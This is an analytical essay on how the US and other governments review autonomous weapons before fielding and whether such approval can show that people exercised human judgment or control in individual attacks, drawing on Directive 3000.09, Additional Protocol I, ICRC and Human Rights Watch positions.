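# Reviews of autonomous weapons before fielding and human control in specific attacks

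## How a weapon gets from approval to an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that finds enemy radars and dives onto them, since the early 1990s. Governments review such weapons before they give them to military units. Officials look at the design, the test record and the training, and lawyers ask whether using the weapon would break the law. Other people make the later decisions about a particular attack. A commander chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, under orders that may not have existed when the officials approved the weapon. This raises the question of how much anyone can learn from the approval about human control in that later attack. The question grew out of a narrower one that a campaign group put to governments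 in Geneva in 2015, about what guidance a weapons review should give to a state's own forces.

### Weapons, attacks and engagements

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many governments use much the same definition. It covers missile interceptors and landmines, though the directive exempts mines from its own rules. It also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override, so long as they need no further input to engage. In 2026 an expert group in Geneva agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object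 that this addition narrows the definition very little, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people too.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive's glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of such a group and expressly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

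The boundary is still hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether drones hunting for single tanks are still engaging the group that an operator selected. The glossary excludes "any tank" as a target group, but it has no rule for how long a group remains the same group once its members separate.

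The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a full mission cycle on their own, according to Just Security, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each engagement. That procedure makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The directive partly covers this case, since weapons that have both modes generally need the same senior approval as autonomous ones.

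An attack is the military action a commander orders. An engagement is one application of force to one target, and an attack may contain many. The difference matters more as weapons run for longer on their own. A drone that searches a valley for six hours may destroy nine vehicles in what its commander still calls one attack. Article 36, a British non-profit that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, told diplomats in 2015 that an attack must be limited in time and space, or the commander cannot gather and weigh the information needed to judge it. According to the group, a user has less control over a weapon's effects if the weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, if it uses broader indicators to identify targets, or if more people and objects nearby happen to match those indicators.

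### The rules that apply

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", a process known as a legal weapons review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews. In a 2016 briefing paper, the British group Article 36 pointed out that states need not publish their reviews, that no international body oversees them, and that fewer than thirty states were then known to have a review process. The ICRC has written guidance for reviewers, but there is no agreed international standard.

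A government may add a policy of its own, and Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public example. It requires that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human judgment, the term US policy uses, means a person's informed decision about whether, where, when and how to use force. Much of the international debate uses the term human control instead, which covers both people's ability to direct, limit and stop a use of force and their use of that ability. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Because the directive is policy and not treaty law, the government can rewrite it when it likes. The White House's *National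 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The law of targeting governs the attack itself. It belongs to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and three of its principles do most of the work:

- *Distinction*: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
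- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions*: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

People apply these rules to each attack separately, using the facts they have. There is disagreement over whether the rules also require a person to make the judgments. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two views. One is that the law regulates effects, so a military may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The other is that the law also requires human beings to do the evaluation. Boulanin and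 colleagues found no general answer in the law on what type and degree of human involvement compliance requires.

### One weapon, from requirement to engagement

Suppose a US command wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive onto, to destroy armored vehicles where the enemy jams radio links. (Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian weapon of roughly this kind, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025.) Under the 2023 directive, many people will have a say in the weapon before it strikes a target.

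The request begins with a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations in a region or for a function such as special operations. It then goes through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assesses the military requirement, including the performance figures the weapon has to meet. At this point both officers are considering general types of vehicle, enemy and terrain.

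A military service, such as the Army, then designs the munition. Its engineers decide which sensor readings will count as an armored vehicle, how long the drone may search, and what an operator can see and switch off. The service also writes the concept of employment, which describes how and in what conditions soldiers should use the weapon. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the weapon before formal development can start. They base their decision on a design, a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

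The Army then tests the munition. If it is a major program, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans and judges whether the results meet the standard. The directive calls for realistic conditions and opponents who adapt. After a year or two of trials, the testers know better than anyone how the munition behaves under the conditions they were able to set up.

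Lawyers carry out the full legal weapons review before fielding, in coordination with the Department's General Counsel. They have the design, the test results and an account of the intended use. The file then returns to the senior officials for the policy review, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research chief. One criterion is that the munition's capabilities, interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. The officials know the intended mission, surroundings and targets, and the enemy countermeasures the Army expects. If any of these later changes substantially, the Army needs a new approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole senior review for urgent military need.

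After approval, the weapon can be fielded, which means released to military units for operational use. Taking a prototype into a real operation counts as fielding, but exercises and experiments don't. The Army must certify that its operators have trained to use the munition within the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. The directive mentions rules of engagement repeatedly without defining them. It also calls for training on the rules that are applicable "or reasonably expected to be applicable", because the munition may first be used years later, in an operation whose rules haven't been written yet.

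When that operation comes, the decisions move to the operational chain of command. The combatant commander must ensure that forces use the munition consistently with its design, testing, training and approval, and under the rules of engagement then in force. Lower-level commanders add control measures, which are limits for one operation. Suppose a brigade commander restricts the munition to attacking tracked armored vehicles within an area of six kilometers by four, for ninety minutes, with an operator watching for as long as the radio link holds. This commander knows things that the officials in Washington could not have known: what reconnaissance reported that morning, where friendly troops are, and whether the people in the two villages inside the area have left.

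When an operator activates the munition, their information about the ground is already some minutes old, and it will get older. Software then compares sensor readings with a stored target profile, and the drone dives when they match. Boulanin and colleagues point out that because the surroundings partly trigger the force, people decide to use it further ahead than they would with another weapon, and they base that decision on assumptions about what the circumstances will be. Those who configure and employ the weapon "will not necessarily know the exact targets, location, timing and circumstances" of the resulting force. If the link to the drone has dropped, the engagement may be over before anyone knows about it.

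### The question from Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for restricting or banning particular arms. Several governments suggested there that careful national reviews could address concerns about these weapons. In a response on 15 April 2015, the group Article 36 assumed that a reviewer assesses a new weapon in its normal, intended circumstances of use and "does not concern herself with the legality of individual attacks". It asked, among other things, what guidance the review should then give the state's own forces to make sure they use the weapon only as intended. Its example was a weapon meant purely for defense. The legal finding alone would not stop a commander from using such a weapon offensively.

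As worded, that question is about guidance to troops. In the same remarks, Article 36 also complained that nobody had made clear how a reviewer should assess the level of human control or judgment a weapon needs to be legal. Together, the two points raise a harder question. People exercise human control, or fail to, in individual attacks, so what can a review properly state about it if the reviewer considers only the weapon's intended use?

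Article 36, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, raised these points because it wanted states to negotiate a prohibition instead of relying on each government to check its own weapons. But the harder question remains whether or not one wants a ban, and it has become more pressing since the treaty's review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is open. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the talks will run until 2028. Until they produce something, much depends on national reviews in the states that conduct them.

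### The argument in four premises

The worry behind the 2015 question is easier to test as an argument. The argument depends on a distinction between capacity, which is what a weapon and its procedures allow people to do, and exercise, which is what they did in a given attack. An operator with an abort button, the training to use it and ten seconds to press it has the capacity to stop an engagement, but whether that operator was looking at the screen is a matter of exercise.

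1. The review certifies that a weapon's design, training and procedures allow human judgment.
2. Whether anyone exercises that judgment depends on facts of the particular attack, and those facts do not exist at the time of the review.
3. Orders set the control that people have over the weapon in use, and the reviewers neither write those orders nor enforce them.
4. Unless somebody examines attacks afterwards, nothing shows whether people exercised the judgment that the weapon and its procedures allowed.

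Therefore approval alone is not evidence of human control in a given attack.

The premises rest on different kinds of fact, and someone could accept one and reject another. The directives and treaties set out what a review certifies. How much a test record can show about a future attack is partly a statistical question. Who writes the orders varies between militaries, and a government could in principle let its reviewers attach binding limits to an approval. The claim about examining attacks afterwards depends on what records a weapon and its unit keep, and on whether anyone checks them when nothing seems to have gone wrong. The conclusion is that approval alone does not show that a person exercised judgment in any particular attack. This can be true even if approval makes human control more likely across many attacks.

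## What governments check before an autonomous weapon is fielded

According to the first premise, a review certifies that a weapon's design, training and procedures allow human judgment. The United States publishes the criteria its officials apply, and they mostly support the premise. But a few criteria deal more directly with actual use than the premise suggests, and one, read literally, requires officials to vouch in advance for how people will behave.

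### Which version is in force

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which Kathleen Hicks approved as Deputy Secretary on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The directive sets conditions for approval, and Breaking Defense also quoted Horowitz as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

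The Department of Defense wrote in 2012 that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated. In 2023 it changed this to say that the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The officials who approve a weapon now "verify" that it meets the criteria, where before they had to "ensure" it. The more modest wording seems right, because no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

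The White House ordered another update on 5 June 2026, due around 3 September, but no published replacement has come to light. Just Security treated the update as still pending in late July. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), a proposal for speeding up weapons reviews, still used the existing policy review as its main example. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have kept a new version private. Either way, outsiders can examine only the 2023 text.

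The June memorandum suggests what a new version might contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and it defines controllability as an ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition describes a capacity, much like the existing wording on human judgment. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyze the risks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as part of the weapon. If the Pentagon adopted this proposal, its officials would review more systems but would know no more about any specific attack.

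### Before formal development

The policy review happens twice. The first, the development review, comes before formal development, which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others. The Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon. A working group advises them and includes members from the offices responsible for acquisition, testing, law and AI. The Department of Defense lists seven things the three officials must verify.

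| What the officials verify before formal development | Kind of fact |
|---|---|
| The design "incorporates the necessary capabilities to allow" appropriate human judgment in the planning and employment processes that the department envisions | Design, with a forecast of use |
| By design, the weapon completes engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend, and otherwise stops or asks an operator for input | Design |
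| The design and the concept of employment together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Design, with a document |
| The design, including its safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity, minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | Design |
| Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, to a standard that fits the harm an unintended engagement could do | Plan |
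| For weapons with AI, plans exist to keep to the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy | Plan |
| Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Document |

There may be no working weapon at this stage. A design can include a map display and an abort command, which can make judgment possible for a crew of the right size with enough time, even if nobody uses them in a given attack. The word "allow" covers the display, the command and perhaps the crew, but not what the crew does.

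The 2012 version required officials to consider whether the design allowed human judgment "in the use of force", but it did not mention how a unit would organize the work. The 2023 version improved on this by adding the words "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". With the loitering munition, for example, an interface that suits one operator watching one drone may be useless to one operator watching twelve, and officials now have a reason to find out which arrangement the Army plans to use. However, they learn only what the Army plans, and a unit short of operators could go from one drone per operator to twelve in its first week.

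Two of the criteria refer to what commanders and operators intend. Officials cannot compare the weapon with anyone's actual intentions, because nobody knows yet who those commanders will be. The officials can check that the munition accepts limits, such as a boundary on a map and a time to stop searching, and that its design keeps it within them. The actual intentions are those of the brigade commander who enters those limits years later.

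The criterion about risks to non-targets is new since 2012, and it is the only one that names the concept of employment. Officials can therefore accept a weak sensor if the procedures for using the weapon make up for it. A munition that sometimes mistakes a tractor for an armored vehicle might pass if its concept of employment keeps it away from farmland. Its safety would then depend on people following the concept of employment, which officials approve without knowing whether people will follow it.

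### Before fielding

By the fielding review, the weapon has been built and tested. The acquisition chief takes over from the research chief for this review, which again has seven criteria.

| What the officials verify before fielding | Kind of fact |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment, and to allow people to use the weapon with care, within the law and under the rules of engagement they can expect | Test result, with a forecast of orders |
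| The weapon has the safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features it needs to minimize failures, and a monitoring regime is in place | Design, with a plan |
| Tests have assessed performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior | Test result |
| Adequate training, tactics and doctrine are available, and operators and commanders use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do | Document, with some evidence of practice |
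| Trained operators can readily understand the design and the interface, see the weapon's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off | Design |
| For weapons with AI, the deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent with" the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Forecast of use |
| Lawyers have completed the full legal review | Document |

Neither of these approvals is required for semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defenses that engage only equipment, or weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the requirements in cases of urgent need, and since 2023 the rules have not expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver power.

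Officials reviewing whether a weapon allows human judgment can now consider demonstrations as well as its design. In 2012, the weapon, its interfaces and its training had to "have demonstrated the capability to allow" judgment. The 2023 wording, "have been demonstrated to allow", drops "capability", although "allow" still means only that judgment is possible. If the Army runs forty trial missions and a civilian truck drives into the search area in six of them, testers can see whether the operators notice the truck and call off the munition. A finding that operators can exercise judgment may therefore rest on cases in which they did. The first premise leaves this out, so it slightly understates what the review can show. However, these are test crews following orders written for a trial, and they probably know they are being graded.

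### How far the criteria reach toward use

Going by the first label in each row, six of the fourteen criteria concern the design, five a document or plan, two a test result and one a forecast of use. None concerns a particular attack, because officials complete the list before any attack has taken place. Less obviously, some of the criteria depend a good deal on assumptions about later conduct.

Rules of engagement are the clearest example. The 2012 version mentioned only applicable rules, while the 2023 version added those "reasonably expected to be applicable", so officials now have to rely partly on predictions about future orders. Since they can't know which order a commander will give, they can ask whether the munition would be usable both when a person must confirm every target and when it is allowed to search alone. A weapon that allows close supervision passes even if no later order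 requires that supervision, provided the officials also consider the looser use appropriate.

On training and doctrine, the text goes further than "allow" and says officials must verify that operators and commanders actually use these materials to understand the weapon. But before fielding, only operators in tests and early training can have used them. Even an operator who understands exactly when a munition tends to mistake a tractor for a tank can still look away at the wrong moment.

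Monitoring is the check that comes closest to real operations. Before the weapon goes to units, officials verify that somebody will watch for changes in the operating environment, in the data the weapon receives, and in its use, where these "could contribute to such failures". The Pentagon's testing chief also sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Tracking use could reveal, for example, that operators had stopped watching the screen after the first month. That would be evidence about how people exercise judgment, obtained partly because officials had checked for monitoring before approving the weapon.

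The directive's glossary defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed, and includes human error among the possible causes. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose an operator wanders off, and the munition finds and destroys the kind of vehicle the commander intended to target. This attack involves neither a failure nor an unintended engagement, although no one was supervising. A monitoring program that looks for failures would be unlikely to record it, even though the operator could have exercised control and did not. Before fielding, officials also verify only that the program exists, since its findings come later.

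The rule on repeat approvals similarly omits the level of supervision. It requires a new approval for substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. A service could move from one operator per munition to one per dozen without changing any of these, so the list itself wouldn't require officials to approve the weapon again. Commanders would still have to use the weapon consistently with its training, doctrine and approval, and someone might argue that reduced supervision breaches that duty.

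The forecast about AI is the best textual evidence against the first premise. Before fielding a weapon with AI, the officials must verify that the use of the AI "will be consistent with" the department's ethical principles. The first of these principles, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, is that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". Together, these requirements mean the officials are verifying that people *will* exercise judgment, not just that the weapon will "allow" them to.

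In the review, officials certify that the weapon, its training and its procedures allow human judgment. For weapons with AI, they also certify an expectation that people will exercise that judgment. This expectation deserves limited weight, partly because the principle behind it covers judgment in developing, deploying and using AI generally, which is broader and vaguer than judgment over force in an attack. More importantly, officials can't verify a prediction about people's behavior the way they can verify that an abort command works. They base the prediction on the design, the test record, the training plan and perhaps their trust in the Army, which is the same evidence that supported the finding that the weapon allows human judgment.

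Officials may ask for more than the criteria require, for example by insisting on watching an ordinary unit run the weapon for a month. Outsiders can't tell, because the Pentagon doesn't discuss individual reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Readers can therefore learn from the public criteria what officials must establish, but not what they have established about any given weapon.

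### Who checks the people who use the weapon

Separately from the fourteen criteria, the directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, any relevant treaties, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The rule dates from 2012, and Garamone (2023) reported in an official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the update kept it. The word "allow" does not appear in this rule, which governs people's conduct in every attack.

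The directive doesn't assign anyone to decide whether the people involved in a particular attack used appropriate care. The approving officials verify that people *could* follow the rule with this weapon and this training, and the services certify that they have trained the operators. Combatant commanders must employ the weapons with appropriate care, so the duty to comply falls on the same chain of command that plans and orders the attacks. The Under Secretary for Policy has "policy oversight" of how forces develop and employ these weapons, which might include examining attacks.

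In June 2026, a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that the department places responsibility for lawful use in "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Defenders of the present system could argue that approval was never meant to prove that people behave well, because commanders already have that duty and face military law if they neglect it. This fairly describes how the department divides the work, but it concedes that approval doesn't show how people behave. The approval file contains no evidence about what happened in an attack. If the chain of command is responsible for what happens there, that evidence has to come from the chain of command or from somebody who examines it.

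The same official also told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each engagement. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that work without it. The official's statement is true only if the phrase means that a person activated the weapon at some point, which is also true of nearly any weapon, including a landmine.

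### What a legal weapons review decides

Wood and Hamilton point out that American forces have conducted legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Directive 5000.01 requires these reviews today. In Wood and Hamilton's summary, the lawyers ask whether a weapon could be used lawfully.

Some weapons are unlawful regardless of how they are used. Treaties ban some by name, such as lasers designed to blind. Others are unlawful because they cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, or because nobody could direct them at a military objective. For most weapons, however, lawfulness depends on use, so reviewers usually consider the normal or expected use they can foresee at the time of the review. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any lawful weapon, for example by shooting a prisoner with a rifle.

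An autonomous weapon's software does part of the work of choosing targets, which reviewers of a rifle can leave almost entirely to the soldier. Reviewers therefore need to know how well the software tells a tank from a tractor in the places where the military expects to use the weapon. This makes the legal finding depend more heavily on test results and on an accurate description of normal use. If the Army describes open steppe and later uses the munition in farming country, the lawyers' reasoning no longer applies, even if they made no mistake.

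Article 36 brings the review somewhat closer to use because it covers use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore conclude that a munition is lawful against armored columns on open ground and unlawful in a town. But they are judging kinds of circumstances rather than a particular attack. For the brigade commander whose search area contains two villages, whether the attack would be proportionate depends on who is still in the villages that morning and what the tanks are doing. A reviewer years earlier can ask whether the munition gives commanders enough information and control to make that assessment, but can't make it for them. Like the officials who conduct the policy review, the lawyers can establish that lawful use is possible, and perhaps that it is likely under stated conditions.

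The Pentagon changed its instructions for legal reviews between the two versions of the directive. Under the 2012 version, reviews "should ensure consistency" with domestic and international law. Under the 2023 version, they "must address" it. The change from "should" to "must" made the duty firmer, but the change from "ensure" to "address" weakened the result the department expects.

Wood and Hamilton note that a weapon's legal review, policy review and operational tests all draw on the same evidence. A weapon that passes all three has therefore not passed three independent checks. If the trials never included a tractor, for example, neither the lawyers nor the senior officials will have a record of how the weapon responds to one. Their agreement can't fill that gap, though it does add something where they apply different standards to the evidence they have.

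Wood and Hamilton want reviews to run alongside development. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, at each company's discretion. They argue that reviewers who start only when a weapon is ready for deployment find defects too late, after engineers have built further versions on top of them. Their proposal would probably produce better designs and faster approvals, but the advisers would still be considering expected use, just earlier and more often.

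Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to speed up the approval of weapons that bring down drones. Military organizations must send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force. Officials must also record any delay or denial of a request to employ such weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo, as Vincent describes it, does not change the legal standard that reviewers apply, but it discourages refusals and delays. A reviewer under that pressure may accept a less detailed description of expected use.

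### British and NATO standards

Other governments word their standards differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional military education website, compares several of them. The United Kingdom's standard is "appropriate human oversight", from the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the defense ministry's rules on dependable AI. The ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", nearly the same words as the American AI principle of 2020. They add that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

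As worded, these standards cover more of how a weapon is used than the American criteria on weapon design do. They refer to oversight, involvement and care, which are things people do, and none of the phrases includes the word "allow". A British official following the wording would have to ask whether people will actually oversee the weapon, while an American official would only have to ask whether they could.

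But before fielding, the British official would have much the same evidence to review: a design, test results, training plans and an account of how the forces expect to use the weapon. The term "context-appropriate" makes the review harder because the context of a particular attack doesn't exist yet. Even if a government's standard covers what people do in attacks, on the day of approval it may have evidence only about what they will be able to do. NATO's sentence on responsibility establishes only who answers for an attack, and a commander can be fully responsible for an attack that nobody was watching.

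## What human judgment in a single attack requires

The second premise is that whether anyone exercises judgment depends on facts about the particular attack, which do not yet exist when officials review the weapon. Testing this premise requires identifying which facts a person needs, and the answer depends on what counts as exercising judgment. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what counts, though less than their different terms suggest.

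### What counts as exercising judgment

A person exercises judgment in an attack if they have information about that attack, think about it, and make a decision that can still affect what the weapon does. A crew that spends the whole attack fixing a radio does not exercise judgment, even if its display is clear and its abort command works well.

Having a person at the console isn't enough either. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, reviews research on people who supervise automated machines. People do this job badly because their attention drifts, and the more reliable a machine seems, the less closely they watch it. John Hawley, a specialist in human-machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that an operator without proper training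 becomes "a warm body at the system's control station".

Human approval of an attack can involve little judgment. Some weapons propose a target and wait for a person to approve it, which nominally makes them remote-controlled. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the person only rubber-stamps the machine's choice, the weapon is effectively autonomous. An officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes has an average of fifteen seconds for each. That may be long enough to confirm a warship on an empty sea, but it is hardly enough to work out who is riding in a truck, and a log of the approvals would not show whether the officer had exercised any judgment.

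People can also exercise judgment without touching the controls. A brigade commander who studies the ground and restricts a munition to one valley for ninety minutes has made a decision about force. So has an operator who watches the screen closely and correctly decides not to intervene. A record of button presses, however, might not distinguish that operator from one who wasn't paying attention.

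Human judgment does not have to be correct. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. As Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People*, radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the team to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His decision was mistaken, but it was informed, and he took responsibility for it at once.

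Ramos concludes that in close ground combat, where soldiers have to read intent and context, machines should inform such decisions but never make them. The story doesn't prove this, because the person in it made the wrong decision despite having good information, and Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. It does show that whether someone exercised judgment is a separate question from whether the attack went well.

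### How much a person has to control

The US government asks for human judgment and avoids the word "control". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), judgment over the use of force requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not to control it manually. This involvement includes determining that forces will use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law. On this reading, the brigade commander could exercise all the required judgment when ordering an attack, even if nobody can steer or recall the munition afterwards.

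The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (reissued with an executive summary in December 2025), starts from the law of targeting. Additional Protocol I places some of its duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that human beings must determine whether each attack is lawful, using the facts of its particular context. They may leave technical tasks to machines, but they must judge whether those tasks are enough for the attack to comply with the law.

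Users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know exactly what will trigger a strike or when. The ICRC therefore wants them to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It thinks they can do this only under strict limits, and it has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, confine the rest to places without civilians, and restrict how long, how widely and how often they can strike.

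Experts disagree about whether people must make every legal assessment in an attack themselves because the legal duties fall on them. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, Boulanin and colleagues report, some experts thought the law requires human evaluation however good the weapon becomes. Others thought better technology could eventually do most of what the law demands, so that a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. The US government made a related argument in a March 2018 white paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, which said that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

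Even so, both schools accepted the same practical measures as a minimum. Users should control the weapon, for example by limiting its target types, search area and running time. They should control its surroundings by choosing places without civilians or keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They should also supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expect most attacks to need all three kinds of control, in proportions that vary with the situation. If an enemy can jam the radio link, for instance, supervision becomes unreliable and the limits on the weapon have to be tighter.

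From this they derive a general requirement that the user have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it, and exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues add that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. An engineer who narrows a target profile and a reviewer who checks it both contribute, but neither can make the commander's decision. This supports the second premise, although someone from the technological school could reply that a good enough weapon would leave the commander with much less to decide.

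The US and ICRC positions overlap a good deal on what should happen before launch and differ mainly on what should happen afterwards. The US reading doesn't require that anyone be able to intervene once the weapon is active. The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon to the maximum extent feasible and, where that isn't feasible, the weapon to destroy or neutralize itself.

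### The complaint about "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed Directive 3000.09 in February 2023. They welcomed its recognition of human judgment but complained that it doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" is, or who determines it.

The US government defended the vagueness of "appropriate" in 2016 and expanded on that defense in another white paper in August 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government called the term flexible because the right level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon.

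The white paper's answer is a good one to anyone who wants one fixed level of judgment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles may have only seconds to fire, and the crew could die if a person had to approve every shot. But a flexible standard doesn't have to be this vague. The proportionality rule is flexible and still specifies the two things a commander must weigh against each other, while "appropriate" specifies nothing to consider. Just Security suggests some factors that could fill the gap, namely the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. The white paper also leaves open who decides what level is appropriate, and a brigade commander may have a different level in mind from the officials who approved the munition.

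Human Rights Watch and the clinic prefer the term "meaningful human control". They want states to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and to ensure that all other autonomous weapons are used only with it. As Just Security points out, "meaningful" is just as ambiguous as "appropriate".

Their case for the word "control" is stronger. Human Rights Watch argues that it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Suppose an operator sees a bus enter the search area and rightly decides to call off the munition, but the link is dead. The operator has exercised judgment but has no control over the munition. A standard that required only an informed decision could still be met in this case.

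The Pentagon removed several references to control when it revised the directive in 2023. An official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to take it out. At least one of the deleted references had little to do with how closely an operator supervises an attack. It mentioned losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", which is a concern about hijacking.

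### What a person has to know and be able to do

These accounts use different words, but satisfying them in a real attack would require much the same things. The table lists six of them and what people can establish about each at different times.

| What the person needs | Before fielding | When planning the attack | While the attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of target | What the sensors respond to, and whether such objects are military by nature, like tanks | Whether an object that is military only because of its current use, like a hotel housing troops, qualifies now | Whether the object about to be hit still qualifies |
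| The area and duration | Which limits the weapon can accept and keep to | The limits for this attack | Whether the weapon is staying within them |
| The civilians likely to be present | General patterns only | Who is there, as far as reconnaissance shows | Who has arrived or left |
| The expected military advantage | Only the general value of such targets | What destroying these targets would gain | Whether it would still gain that |
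| How long the information stays valid | How fast conditions tend to change in such places | An estimate for this place and day | Whether the estimate has held |
| How to stop the weapon | Whether the mechanism works in tests | Who will watch, and over what link | Whether the link is up and someone is ready to use it |

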